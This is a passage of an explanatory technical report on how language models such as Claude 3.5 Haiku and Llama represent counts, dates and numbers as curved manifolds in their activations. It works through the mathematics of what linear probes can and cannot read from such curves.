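# Numbers, counts and positions on curves inside language models, and what linear probes can read from them

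## How a model can hold a quantity, and what a linear probe measures

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Good predictions often depend on a quantity, such as the year a film came out or the number of characters already on a line. The network can hold a quantity only as a pattern in its activations, which are long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, have found such patterns for counts, dates and places. Many of these patterns are curves, meaning that the activations follow a bent path as the quantity grows. The linear probe, the field's standard tool for reading a quantity from activations, measures distance along a straight direction. It is therefore not obvious what a probe's success or failure shows about a quantity represented on a curve.

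Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, predicts line breaks in text that wraps at a fixed width. In one of their prompts, the current line has reached 42 characters, the earlier lines imply a limit of about 50, and the next word, "aluminum", takes up ten characters with its space and full stop. The word won't fit, so the correct prediction is a line break. A human reader can see how long the line is, but the model's input is a sequence of integers, one for each token (a word or a fragment of a word), and none of them gives the line's length. The model has to compute the length and represent the result somewhere in its activations.

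### Where a count can sit

Language models of this kind are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and then passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, and both do their work by adding something to the token's vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, give the rule for one layer, which in words is:

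activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

The running total is the token's residual stream. At any depth it equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

Attention heads carry information between tokens. A head gives each earlier token a weight, which is high when the current token's "query" vector matches the earlier token's "key" vector. It then adds a weighted mix of the earlier tokens' information to the current token's stream. An MLP handles one token at a time. It expands the activation into a larger set of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the original size. A character count needs information from several tokens because it adds up the lengths of different words.

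The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would not change the computation. Researchers therefore look for a count along a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many coordinates, rather than in a single coordinate.

### One direction or several

The simplest way for a model to hold a character count would be along one direction, with activations further along it for longer lines. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this idea. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes its strict form as two claims, that every representation in the model lies along a one-dimensional line and that an activation is the sum of a small number of these representations. If that holds, projecting an activation onto the right direction measures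 the quantity, and adding more of that direction to the activation raises it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's name to a 1976 cognitive science paper, which used it for the idea that people encode numerical samples along an imaginary number line. The survey counts 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, all but five of them from 2023 or later.

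Under a looser form of the hypothesis, a quantity can occupy a subspace spanned by a few directions. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, which takes two directions. They also give a test for whether two directions belong together. A pair is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active at the same time. Latitude and longitude could split into independent parts, but a circle cannot, because a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to at most two values, however the axes are turned.

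Whether the weekday circle counts as "linear" depends partly on the definition. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates the idea that features are one-dimensional from the idea that they behave linearly. His group's earlier definition had combined the two. Linear behaviour means that features present together add up and that a more intense feature is a longer vector in the same direction. A circle can behave linearly in this sense and still need two dimensions. Olah thinks linear behaviour matters far more, since most existing methods can adapt to multi-dimensional features but few would work if representations did not add. The mathematical paper *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, which is how precisely the next layer can recover a stored feature. Accessibility is closer to what a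 probe measures than representation is.

The literature also draws a separate distinction between a "strong" and a "weak" hypothesis. Lee and colleagues explain that the strong version holds that all features are linear directions, while the weak version holds that some are. Circles and spirals count against the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can reply that any counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is testable only if it specifies a model, a location inside it, a feature and a dataset.

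### Two kinds of linear probe

A regression probe is one weighted sum. For an activation x it predicts

ŷ = w·x + b

where w holds one weight per coordinate and b is a constant. The researcher runs many texts through the model, records the activations together with the known values of the quantity, and chooses w and b to make the squared errors as small as possible. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

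A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the mean scores 0.

An activation has so many coordinates that a probe can fit coincidences in its training examples, so researchers test it on examples it wasn't fitted to. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, collected activations for 29,503 songs, films and books with known release dates, fitted his probes on half of them and tested on the rest. On new data R² can fall below zero, which means the probe does worse than guessing the mean. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, probed small models for how deeply a bracket was nested. On sequences unlike the training data, the probes' predictions still tended to rise with the true depth, but their scale was wrong enough to make R² negative.

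A classification probe computes one weighted sum, or score, for each possible value, with separate weights for each. To read a count between 1 and 150, it computes 150 scores and predicts the value with the highest score. Training converts the scores into probabilities and adjusts the weights to make the correct value more probable. The probe doesn't use the fact that 42 is next to 43, and it can use a different direction for every count. Accuracy, the share of exactly right answers, is the natural measure for this probe, but for a quantity it helps to report how large the errors are as well.

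Gurnee and colleagues fitted both regression and classification probes to the character count. Their regression probe reached an R² of 0.985 on activations after layer 1. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 150, the variance is about 1,875, and the 1.5 percent the probe leaves unexplained corresponds to a typical error of about five characters. Their classification probes also missed by about five. That error is larger than the difference that decides the aluminum prompt, where eight characters are left and ten are needed. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the count took up several dimensions, so the high R² did not mean that it lay along a single line.

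Low scores are harder to interpret, because the information may be missing, the probe may be too simple for the form it takes, or the researcher may be probing for the wrong quantity. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Neel Nanda and others on a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99 percent of the time. Gurnee and colleagues also made little progress with their early probes, and later realised that they had been fitting them to quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a blend of position and line width.

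A stronger probe, such as a small neural network, might raise a low score. Barez and colleagues advise caution, because a flexible probe may itself compute the property from other information, or even from noise. They recommend simple probes where possible, together with a control task in which the same probe learns randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is little evidence that the model represents the property.

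### Curves, and the tools for finding them

One number, the distance along a wire, fixes the position of a bead on it, so the wire has an intrinsic dimension of 1. If the wire bends through all three dimensions of a room, its embedding dimension is 3. Straightening it would reduce the embedding dimension to 1 without changing the intrinsic dimension. A feature manifold, the set of points in activation space that a model's representation passes through as one quantity varies, also has both kinds of dimension. In Modell's account, a range of values such as a span of years gives a curve, a circular quantity gives a loop, and a pair of map coordinates gives a sheet, any of which may twist through more dimensions than the quantity needs.

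An activation carries information about the token besides the quantity, so it does not lie on the quantity's curve. Modell writes the activation as a sum of two terms, one for the quantity's point on the curve and one for all the remaining content. A regression probe projects this sum onto a single line, so its output includes a contribution from the remaining content as well as from the quantity.

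"Intrinsic dimension" can be confusing because the term is used both for a single count, where it is 1, and for the whole cloud of activations, in which many things vary at once. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak values of about 19 to 22 for the whole cloud, across six models whose activations have between 768 and 2,048 coordinates.

To see the curve, researchers first average all activations that share a value, which largely cancels the unrelated content and leaves one centroid per value. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the centroids vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. For the 150 centroids of the character count in layer 2 of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found that six directions captured 95 percent of the variance. Olah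 warns that the small components left out of a clean-looking picture may not be noise, since the model may need them to keep neighbouring points apart.

PCA on centroids requires labels, so the researcher must already have a quantity in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate small network, can be trained without labels. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activation has coordinates, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of only a few of them. Researchers then look at the texts on which each direction is active and try to work out what it represents. When the activations lie on a curve, each direction tends to be active on one stretch of it, and the stretches overlap. Using a related dictionary method, Gurnee and colleagues found ten such directions for the character count, each active over its own range of line positions.

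### Present, readable and used

Information about a quantity is present in an activation if some function could recover the quantity from it. If a model gives every number from 0 to 999 its own activation, for example, a lookup table can recover the number, however haphazard the arrangement. Information is readable by a given probe if that probe, once fitted, recovers the quantity on new data to a stated tolerance. It is used if the model's output depends on it. Lee and colleagues include the last two conditions in their definition of a linear representation, calling them "formation" and "use", and treat them as logically separate claims that need different experiments. Even if a linear probe fails, the model may still use the information, because its attention heads and MLPs are not limited to one weighted sum.

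Researchers can test whether a model uses a quantity it represents by intervening on its activations. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one input, replaces part of an activation with a value from elsewhere, continues the computation, and measures how much the output changes. Gurnee and colleagues did this to the aluminum prompt by subtracting the centroid for the true count and adding the centroid for another. Making this swap only within the six-dimensional subspace changed whether the model predicted a line break, which is good evidence that the model uses the information in that subspace. A model can also come to use such information during training. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that removing the character-count subspace from a small line-breaking transformer had no effect early in training but began to have one as the curve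 formed.

Researchers can also delete the direction a probe has found and check whether the model's performance drops, a method called amnesic probing. A drop suggests that the model uses the information in that direction. If performance doesn't drop, that is weaker evidence that the information goes unused, as Barez and colleagues point out, because the model may hold a second copy of it or reach the same answer by another route.

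The bracket models of Sharma and colleagues show that a probe can read a quantity from a model without revealing how much the model relies on it. These transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, learned to close nested brackets of many types in the right order. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's predictions of nesting depth correlated at 0.67 with the truth, yet deleting the depth direction did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a randomly chosen link. But when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the attention head's queries and keys instead, they found that the probed directions do help determine where the head attends.

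Even when a probe succeeds, its weights don't reliably show what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a true-or-false probe into sparse-autoencoder features and removed different sets of them from the model. The features most aligned with the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's answers, and the researchers had to remove features to find out which ones did.

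## The mathematics: what a straight readout recovers from a curve, and why curves form

A regression probe computes one weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, so what it can recover from a curve depends on the curve's shape. An exact rule for this dependence explains why a probe can score almost perfectly on a curve that turns through half a circle, and why it can score zero on some properties that the activation fully determines.

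### The span rule

Let z be a quantity, such as a count or a year, and let φ(z) be the point on the feature manifold for the value z. If the manifold occupies d dimensions, that point has the form

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

The u's are fixed, linearly independent directions in activation space. Each f is a function of z that gives the curve's coordinate along the matching direction. A circle needs two functions, a cosine and a sine, while an evenly spaced straight line needs only z itself, up to scale and shift.

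A probe with weights w and constant b turns the point into

w·φ(z) + b = (w·u₁)f₁(z) + … + (w·u_d)f_d(z) + b

The researcher can give each number w·u any value by choosing w. The probe can therefore output any weighted sum of the f's plus a constant, and nothing else. This set of functions is called the span of the f's. When the target lies outside the span, least squares picks the closest function inside it, and R² is the share of the target's variance that this function captures. More training data does not remove the remaining error.

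Modell proves a lemma for real activations, x = φ(z) + η, where η is whatever else the activation holds. He assumes that η is statistically independent of z. The average of η is then the same for every value of z, so the probe's average output over all texts with the same z is w·φ(z) plus a constant. The other content therefore scatters the probe's predictions without adding to the functions it can read.

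The lemma is about finding the linear probe and the function of z, with mean zero and variance one, that together give the smallest expected squared error. For any given probe, the best-fitting function is the probe's average output at each value of z, which lies in the span of the original f's. Repeating the search, with each new function uncorrelated with the earlier ones, gives a set of functions with exactly this span after d rounds. Regressing the activations on each function then recovers its corresponding direction. The shape of the curve and the list of linearly readable functions are therefore equivalent descriptions, and Modell uses this equivalence to build a method for finding curves.

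The independence assumption matters in practice. Suppose a model's activations for song titles also represent genre, and most of the rap songs in the dataset are recent. The average of η then changes with the year, and a probe can predict the year partly from the genre, even if the model has no curve for years. The lemma also assumes unlimited data. For the largest current models, Modell estimates that a researcher might need tens of thousands of examples to get close to the lemma's result.

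Scatter from other content can make R² low even for a function inside the span. In layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, an open model from Meta, Modell found five functions of a work's release date that together separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Linear probes read these functions with R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on new data. These scores are modest but still informative about shape, because every linear readout of an evenly spaced straight line rises or falls steadily with the year and so cannot peak in one decade.

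### Three worked examples

The calculations in these examples are original to this report. They leave out all other content, so any shortfall in a score comes from the curve's shape.

**Values on a half circle.** Let z run evenly from 0 to π, and place each value at the point (cos z, sin z). The probe can read any combination a·cos z + b·sin z + c, and z itself is not one of these. The sine is symmetric about the midpoint and contributes nothing to the fit. The cosine falls steadily from 1 to −1, which makes it a good stand-in. The variance of z is π²/12, the variance of cos z is 1/2, and their covariance is −2/π, so

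R² = (2/π)² / (1/2 × π²/12) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986

This is almost exactly the 0.985 that Gurnee and colleagues obtained for the character count. A researcher can't tell from such a score whether the values lie along a line or a half circle, but the probe's errors are more informative. If the half circle held counts from 1 to 150, the probe would overestimate the lowest counts by about 14 and underestimate the highest by the same amount, with a typical error of about five across all counts. Plotted against the true count, these errors would form a smooth S-shaped curve, whereas random scatter around a straight line would leave no such pattern.

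A linear probe can score perfectly even when the values it reads lie on a curve. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) describes an arc on which one coordinate is proportional to z and a second is set so that every vector has length one. A probe on the first coordinate recovers z with an R² of 1.

**Digits on a full circle.** Now place the digits 0 to 9 around one circle, 36 degrees apart. The digit's value climbs from 0 to 9 and then drops back to 0, and no combination of one cosine and one sine has a jump like that. Regression gives

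R² = 6 / (99 × sin² 18°) ≈ 0.63

A ten-way linear classifier can identify the digit exactly, even though this score alone might suggest that the model represents the digit only roughly. If the classifier's weights for each digit point toward that digit's position on the circle, then when the true digit is k, the score for digit j is the cosine of 36° × (k − j). This is 1 for the correct digit and at most 0.81 for any other, so the classifier is always right. Each of its ten scores obeys the span rule, but picking the largest is not a linear operation, which is why the classifier can recover information that a single weighted sum cannot.

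A linear probe cannot recover parity from the same circle. Suppose the target is +1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones. This target has a period of 2, and over the ten digits it is uncorrelated with the circle's two coordinates, which have a period of 10. The best weights are therefore all zero, and R² is exactly 0. A two-way linear classifier does little better, because a straight line through the circle can classify at most six of the ten digits correctly. An MLP in a later layer could still compute parity from the circle, because each digit has its own position. If the code also includes the Fourier feature with period 2, which equals the target, a linear probe can read parity directly and R² becomes 1.

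### Capacity against resolution

The span rule also suggests why a model might bend its codes. Each layer of a transformer begins by applying linear maps to the residual stream, so a later layer can most easily compute the functions in the span. Modell and colleagues work this out for a quantity z between 0 and 1. If later layers need only z, an arc in two dimensions is enough. If they need every polynomial in z up to order p, the curve needs p + 2 dimensions. Modell and colleagues offer this as a working hypothesis about what training favours, and do not test it.

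Gurnee and colleagues argue that Claude 3.5 Haiku must distinguish neighbouring character counts to decide whether the next word fits, so the difference between their activations must exceed the noise. If the model placed 150 counts along a single ray with just enough spacing for this, the vector for count 150 would be far longer than the vector for count 1, which causes problems in a transformer. Shrinking the ray would blur neighbouring counts together. Normalisation adds another problem, because transformers rescale activations to a standard length before a layer reads them, which discards differences in length and keeps only differences in angle. All the points on a straight ray fit within 180 degrees, so 150 of them would be at best about 1.2 degrees apart on average.

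The model could instead give every count its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Neighbouring counts would then be easy to tell apart, but a single quantity would take up 150 dimensions that the model needs for other things. Gurnee and colleagues note that such a code would also be sensitive to errors in the model's estimate. Every pair of counts would be equally dissimilar, so mistaking 42 for 43 would be as harmful as mistaking 42 for 142.

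A rippled manifold is a compromise that keeps all the vectors at a similar length, uses a handful of dimensions, and bends often enough to keep neighbours apart. For example, if 150 counts are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 2.4 degrees apart, a distance of 0.04. Adding a second circle of the same size, which the counts go around 15 times, puts neighbours 36 degrees apart on that circle, a distance of 0.62. Counts 42 and 52 coincide on the second circle, so the first is still needed to distinguish them.

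By this argument, a quantity with a smaller range should need fewer dimensions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found that two dimensions capture 92 percent of the variance for the number of characters remaining on the line, measured for values below 40. The full character count takes six dimensions to reach 95 percent.

Their second reason for the extra dimensions is computational. An attention head compares two quantities by taking the dot product of their vectors after a linear map. If each quantity lies along a single direction, the dot product is just the product of the two numbers, which grows steadily without marking any threshold. If both lie on curves, the head can rotate one curve relative to the other so the dot product peaks when the quantities differ by a particular amount.

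### Ringing

Compressing a code into a few dimensions leaves a recognisable pattern. Gurnee and colleagues start with an ideal arrangement of points around a circle, in which each point's vector is similar to those of its neighbours and orthogonal to all the rest. The table of cosine similarities between all pairs of vectors has high values in a band along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With 150 points, the arrangement needs 150 dimensions. To fit it into five, they keep the five eigenvectors of the table with the largest eigenvalues, which gives the best five-dimensional least-squares approximation.

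Each row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any table with this property are cosine and sine waves, and each eigenvalue is the amount of that wave in the band's profile. For a smooth, narrow band the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The five that remain are a constant, a cosine and sine that go round once, and a cosine and sine that go round twice. When the band is very narrow, the similarity between two points separated by an angle θ is then close to proportional to

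1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ

As a fraction of its value at θ = 0, this sum falls to zero at 72 degrees, reaches −0.25 near 104 degrees, and rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees. This alternation is called ringing, after the ripples that appear in a sharp pulse rebuilt from too few waves.

Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the centroids for the character counts, the weights of their classification probes and the dictionary directions. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and those for counts further away still are similar again. The similarity of two activations is therefore a poor guide to the difference between their counts, except when the counts are close. Over the first four layers the peaks become narrower and the outer rings stronger, as the construction predicts. Waves also fit the real curve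 well, explaining at most 10 percent less variance than the same number of principal components, which by definition explain the most possible. To explain why the fit is not closer, Gurnee and colleagues point out that the construction does not include dilation, the model's coarser resolution at higher counts.

To see whether ripples also form without matrix algebra, they ran a physical simulation of 100 points that move on the unit sphere in six-dimensional space. The points have a fixed order around a loop, and each one attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels the others. They settle into a rippled curve, and the table of similarities shows two rings. The curve bends more when the zone of attraction is narrower or there are more dimensions. In three dimensions it looks like the seam of a baseball, much like the curves that Modell and colleagues plotted for colours,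 dates and years.

The simulation shows that crowding many ordered points into a few dimensions is enough to produce ripples. It doesn't show that training a language model works this way, because its forces stand in for whatever pressures training exerts, and Gurnee and colleagues set the width of the attraction to match their probes' error. The simulated curves also generally lack one property of the model's curve. An attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku applies a linear map that slides the character-count curve along itself, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. This is possible for a curve made of Fourier waves, because rotating the circle for each frequency by a suitable angle moves each point to the next one. Crowding alone therefore doesn't explain why the model's curve is so close to a combination of waves.

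### Symmetry in the training text

The statistics of ordinary writing supply a possible answer. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. An embedding algorithm such as word2vec gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j occur close together. Earlier work had shown that the learned vectors approximate the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

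M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

An entry is positive when two words appear together more often than chance would produce, and negative when they do so less often.

Their central assumption is translation symmetry. For words that name points on a scale, such as months, the excess of co-occurrences depends only on the distance between the points:

P_ij = P_i P_j × C(distance between i and j)

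January and February, on this assumption, exceed chance by the same factor as November and December. For evenly spaced words on a closed loop, each row of M is then a shifted copy of the row above, as in the ringing construction, and the eigenvectors are again waves. Karkada and colleagues prove that, along its principal components, the embedding of a word at position x has the coordinates

√λ₁ cos(k₁x), √λ₁ sin(k₁x), √λ₂ cos(k₂x), √λ₂ sin(k₂x), …

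up to a common scale. The k's are the frequencies of the waves, and each λ is the strength of that frequency in the function C. In Wikipedia, C falls off roughly exponentially with distance, and the slowest waves are then the largest. The two leading components of the twelve months therefore form a circle, and the third adds a ripple that bends the circle into a saddle. For a scale with two ends, such as historical years, Karkada and colleagues derive an open curve, also made of waves but with frequencies that are not whole multiples of one another.

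They also prove that, given the r largest components, the best linear probe for position computes the Fourier series of x, using only the waves in those components. For a loop, the unexplained share of the variance falls at least as fast as 1/r, and for positions on a two-dimensional map at least as fast as 1/√r. Direct calculation for a finely divided loop gives an R² of 0.61 from one cosine and sine pair, 0.76 from two pairs and 0.83 from three. Position is much easier to recover on a scale with two ends. If C falls to about a third of its starting value over half the length of the scale, the first component alone gives an R² of about 0.95. If C falls more slowly, R² approaches 96/π⁴, the value for the half circle, because the first component is then half a wave. The theory therefore predicts high R² values for years that lie on a curve.

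Karkada and colleagues fitted such probes to embeddings of the years from 1900 to 2020, training each on 60 years and testing it on the other 60. The training error fell at the predicted rate as they added components. At 60 components, as many as there were training examples, the training error fell to zero and the error on new years rose sharply. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, removed that peak.

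The symmetry holds only approximately in real text. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles are about those years. The word "May" sits off the circle of months because it is also a common verb. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, also has the circle of months and the curve of years. In that model, a prompt that makes clear "May" is a month moves it back towards the circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) measures how closely the symmetry holds in a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia. Averaging the co-occurrences of all month pairs the same distance apart predicts the co-occurrences of individual pairs with an R² of 0.87. The embeddings match the predicted positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, against 0.35 when the month labels are shuffled. The paper also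 extends the proof from shifts along a scale to any group of symmetries, and confirms its predictions for the chords in Bach's chorales.

Word embeddings can arrange the months in a circle even without data on how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by editing the co-occurrence matrix, though they describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months appear together. They set the entry for every pair of months to zero, the value for unrelated words, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the erased co-occurrence values.

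The information came from other words, such as "ski", which appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which does the reverse. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Karkada and colleagues explain this with a model in which the time of year raises and lowers the frequency of many words at once. Translation symmetry follows from this model, so it no longer has to be assumed. The leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while the edit changes only 144 entries, so with enough such words the edit has almost no effect on the leading eigenvectors. This works only if the embedding has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words. With as many dimensions as words, the vectors would reproduce the edited matrix, including its zeros.

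The proofs cover word embeddings. For language models, the evidence is that the predicted and observed shapes look alike. The proofs also assume that M has no negative eigenvalues, which is false for Wikipedia. Karkada and colleagues show that a weaker assumption is enough, but the simpler version they use for their predictions usually gets the overall size of the waves wrong, though not their frequencies or relative sizes. A more important limitation for counts is that the theory concerns words that name values. No word in the text names the number of characters on the current line, since the model computes that number afresh at each token. Something other than co-occurrence between number words must therefore shape that curve, and the capacity argument is the better candidate.

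Experiments with small trained networks also suggest that correlations in the data may fix the geometry of features only when dimensions are scarce. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes autoencoders, networks that compress their input and rebuild it, trained on artificial data whose features were correlated around a loop, a figure of eight or a sphere. Linear networks and networks with a simple nonlinearity arranged the features similarly when compressing to two or three dimensions, but differently with more dimensions, such as eight. For number tokens, periodic structure is present even in raw word frequencies, with no model involved, and *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that this structure does not guarantee a successful probe.

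### Distance along the curve

Ringing makes the similarity of two distant points hard to interpret. Modell and colleagues ask when similarity does carry information about the quantity, and their answer depends only on points that are close together. They treat a quantity as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the number of days between two dates, and make two hypotheses. The first, continuous correspondence, is that each value has its own direction in activation space and that the direction changes continuously with the value. The curve then has the same topology as the quantity. The second is that for nearby values the cosine similarity depends only on the distance, and falls as the distance grows:

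cosine similarity of φ(z) and φ(z′) = g(d²)

Here d is the distance between z and z′, and g is a smooth function that decreases at zero.

From these they prove that the length of any path along the curve is proportional to the length of the matching path through the values, with the constant √(−2g′(0)). The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. When the distance d between two values is small, the cosine similarity of their vectors is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the distance between the vectors is about √(−2g′(0)) × d. Adding up these distances over many small steps gives the length of the whole path. The proof does not constrain the similarity between distant values, which may oscillate as d grows.

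Modell and colleagues tested this on colours and dates in text embeddings from OpenAI, and on years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. To estimate distance along each curve, they linked every point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through the links. For dates, this distance had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them around the yearly cycle. The support was weaker for colours. The years came out in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones, so distance along the curve did not match the number of years between them. When they instead measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation between the distances rose to 0.99.

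The result for years is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears in the figure. For any smooth curve that represents a single number, some rescaling of the number makes distances along the curve proportional to differences in the rescaled number, so a researcher who picks the scale afterwards can always find one that fits. The result supports the theory because such a simple scale worked. The stretching of recent years is also hard to reconcile with exact translation symmetry, under which every pair of consecutive years would be equally far apart.

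The two theories also differ in how similarity falls at short distances. If it falls exponentially with distance, as Karkada and colleagues find for co-occurrence, then near zero it falls in proportion to d, not d². The complete curve would then be infinitely jagged, its length would keep growing as the values were sampled more finely, and the second hypothesis would fail. Keeping only a limited number of waves makes the curve smooth again. This may partly explain why Modell and colleagues generally had to reduce the text embeddings to a few principal components before the distances matched. Their own explanation is that the remaining components hold richer kinds of similarity than a simple scale can express. They also report that the neighbour-linking method sometimes connects two stretches of a curve across a gap, and that a researcher often has to remove such links by hand.

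Neither the theory of distance nor the capacity argument covers comparisons between different quantities. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the extra curvature exists because the model arranges related manifolds from different domains so that simple maps can compare them. If so, an analyst studying one quantity alone would find bends that serve no purpose for that quantity.

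The assumption of continuity can also fail. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined the circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B and two other models. If the seven weekday centroids lay on a continuous ring, the points between Monday and Tuesday would mean something, perhaps a time late on Monday. When they gave the model sentences that named both a day and an hour, 99.8 percent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring. Stating the hour moved an activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as the hour did. In tens of thousands of web page excerpts, the activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them.

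Under continuous correspondence, a quantity with seven separate values gives seven separate points. The co-occurrence theory also predicts positions only for words that exist. Researchers produce the continuous ring by fitting a curve through the points. For years or character counts, the values lie so close together that the gaps matter less for reading the quantity, but a smooth plot of their centroids is no better evidence that the model uses the positions in between.

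## Probes compared on number tokens in released models

Written numbers are convenient for comparing probes because researchers know each number's true value, can generate as many examples as they need, and can choose from several model families that give every integer from 0 to 999 its own token. Even so, studies published between 2024 and 2026 reached opposite conclusions. The earlier ones found a linear and rather imprecise code, while later ones found a code made of waves, from which a probe can recover almost every number exactly. Much of the disagreement comes from what each probe had to predict and how the researchers scored it.

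### Linear probes that came close

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave 9,000 addition problems to LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The numbers had 2 to 10 digits, with 1,000 problems for each length. These models split numbers into single digits, so the researchers took the activation at the last digit, when the model has processed the whole number. At every layer, they fitted a regression probe to the base-2 logarithm of the number, because the raw values cover too wide a range for a stable fit. R² was high at all layers, including the first.

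At every layer, the probe's estimate came within 1 percent of the true value less than half the time. The paper's first version, *Language Models Understand Numbers, at Least Partially* (2024), scored exact matches instead and described the stored numbers as "compressed".

A probe can have a very high R² and a poor hit rate here because the numbers span nine orders of magnitude. By direct calculation, the number of digits alone accounts for 99 percent of the variance in the logarithm, so a probe that could read only a number's length would have an R² of 0.99. A probe with a typical error of 1 percent would have an R² of about 0.999997. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the probe behaved as if it read mostly length, since its predictions for numbers of the same length fell into horizontal bands. By layer 10, its predictions followed the true values closely. Zhu and colleagues also replaced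 each real number with a random one of the same length and fitted probes to those. These probes did consistently worse, so the original probes must have recovered more than length.

Zhu and colleagues trained MLP probes with 256 hidden units on the same activations to test whether the code was linear. The squared error was not clearly lower than with linear probes, and they concluded that the models encode numbers linearly, "or at least near-linearly". They did not rule out a more precise code that a linear probe could not read.

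Their interventions on Mistral-7B give mixed evidence about whether the model uses what the probes read. Adding the probe's direction to the activations in layers 14 to 19 made the model answer with a larger sum in 73 percent of cases, far more often than a baseline intervention did. But any larger answer counted as a success, and the changes were not precise. For 2936 + 3519, the model answered 12515 after the intervention, while the correct sum is 6455. At each digit of a number, a probe can read the value of all the digits so far. But when the researchers used activation patching to replace the activation at the last digit of 5678 with the one at the last digit of 9999, the model added as if the number were 5679, so the addition used only the last digit from the patched activation, not the whole value.

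Later work supports the finding that approximate size is linearly readable. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that one linear probe can read the logarithm of numerals in both decimal and scientific notation, with an R² above 0.998 on synthetic text and 0.51 in a harder setting. Even on synthetic text, the relative error is about 2.3 percent. In the same paper, a linear classifier could tell which of two numerals was larger more than 90 percent of the time, while the models answered correctly only 50 to 70 percent of the time when asked. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues could linearly reconstruct numbers from the major providers' text embeddings with an R² of at least 0.95, though less well as the number of decimal places grew. For integers spread evenly from 0 to 999, an R² of 0.95 would mean a typical error of about 65.

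### Digits instead of magnitudes

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, observed that models' errors on numerical tasks are scattered across the digits. For example, a model may get the hundreds wrong but the tens and units right. If it represented only a number's approximate size, its wrong answers should be close to the right ones. The paper proposed that models represent a number digit by digit, with each digit on a circle. In two models that split numbers into tokens differently, probes recovered the individual digits accurately but not the value of the whole number. Levy and Geva also edited digits by moving their representations around the circles. Adding 5 modulo 10, for example, is half a turn and changes a 7 into a 2. These edits often changed the model's number as intended.

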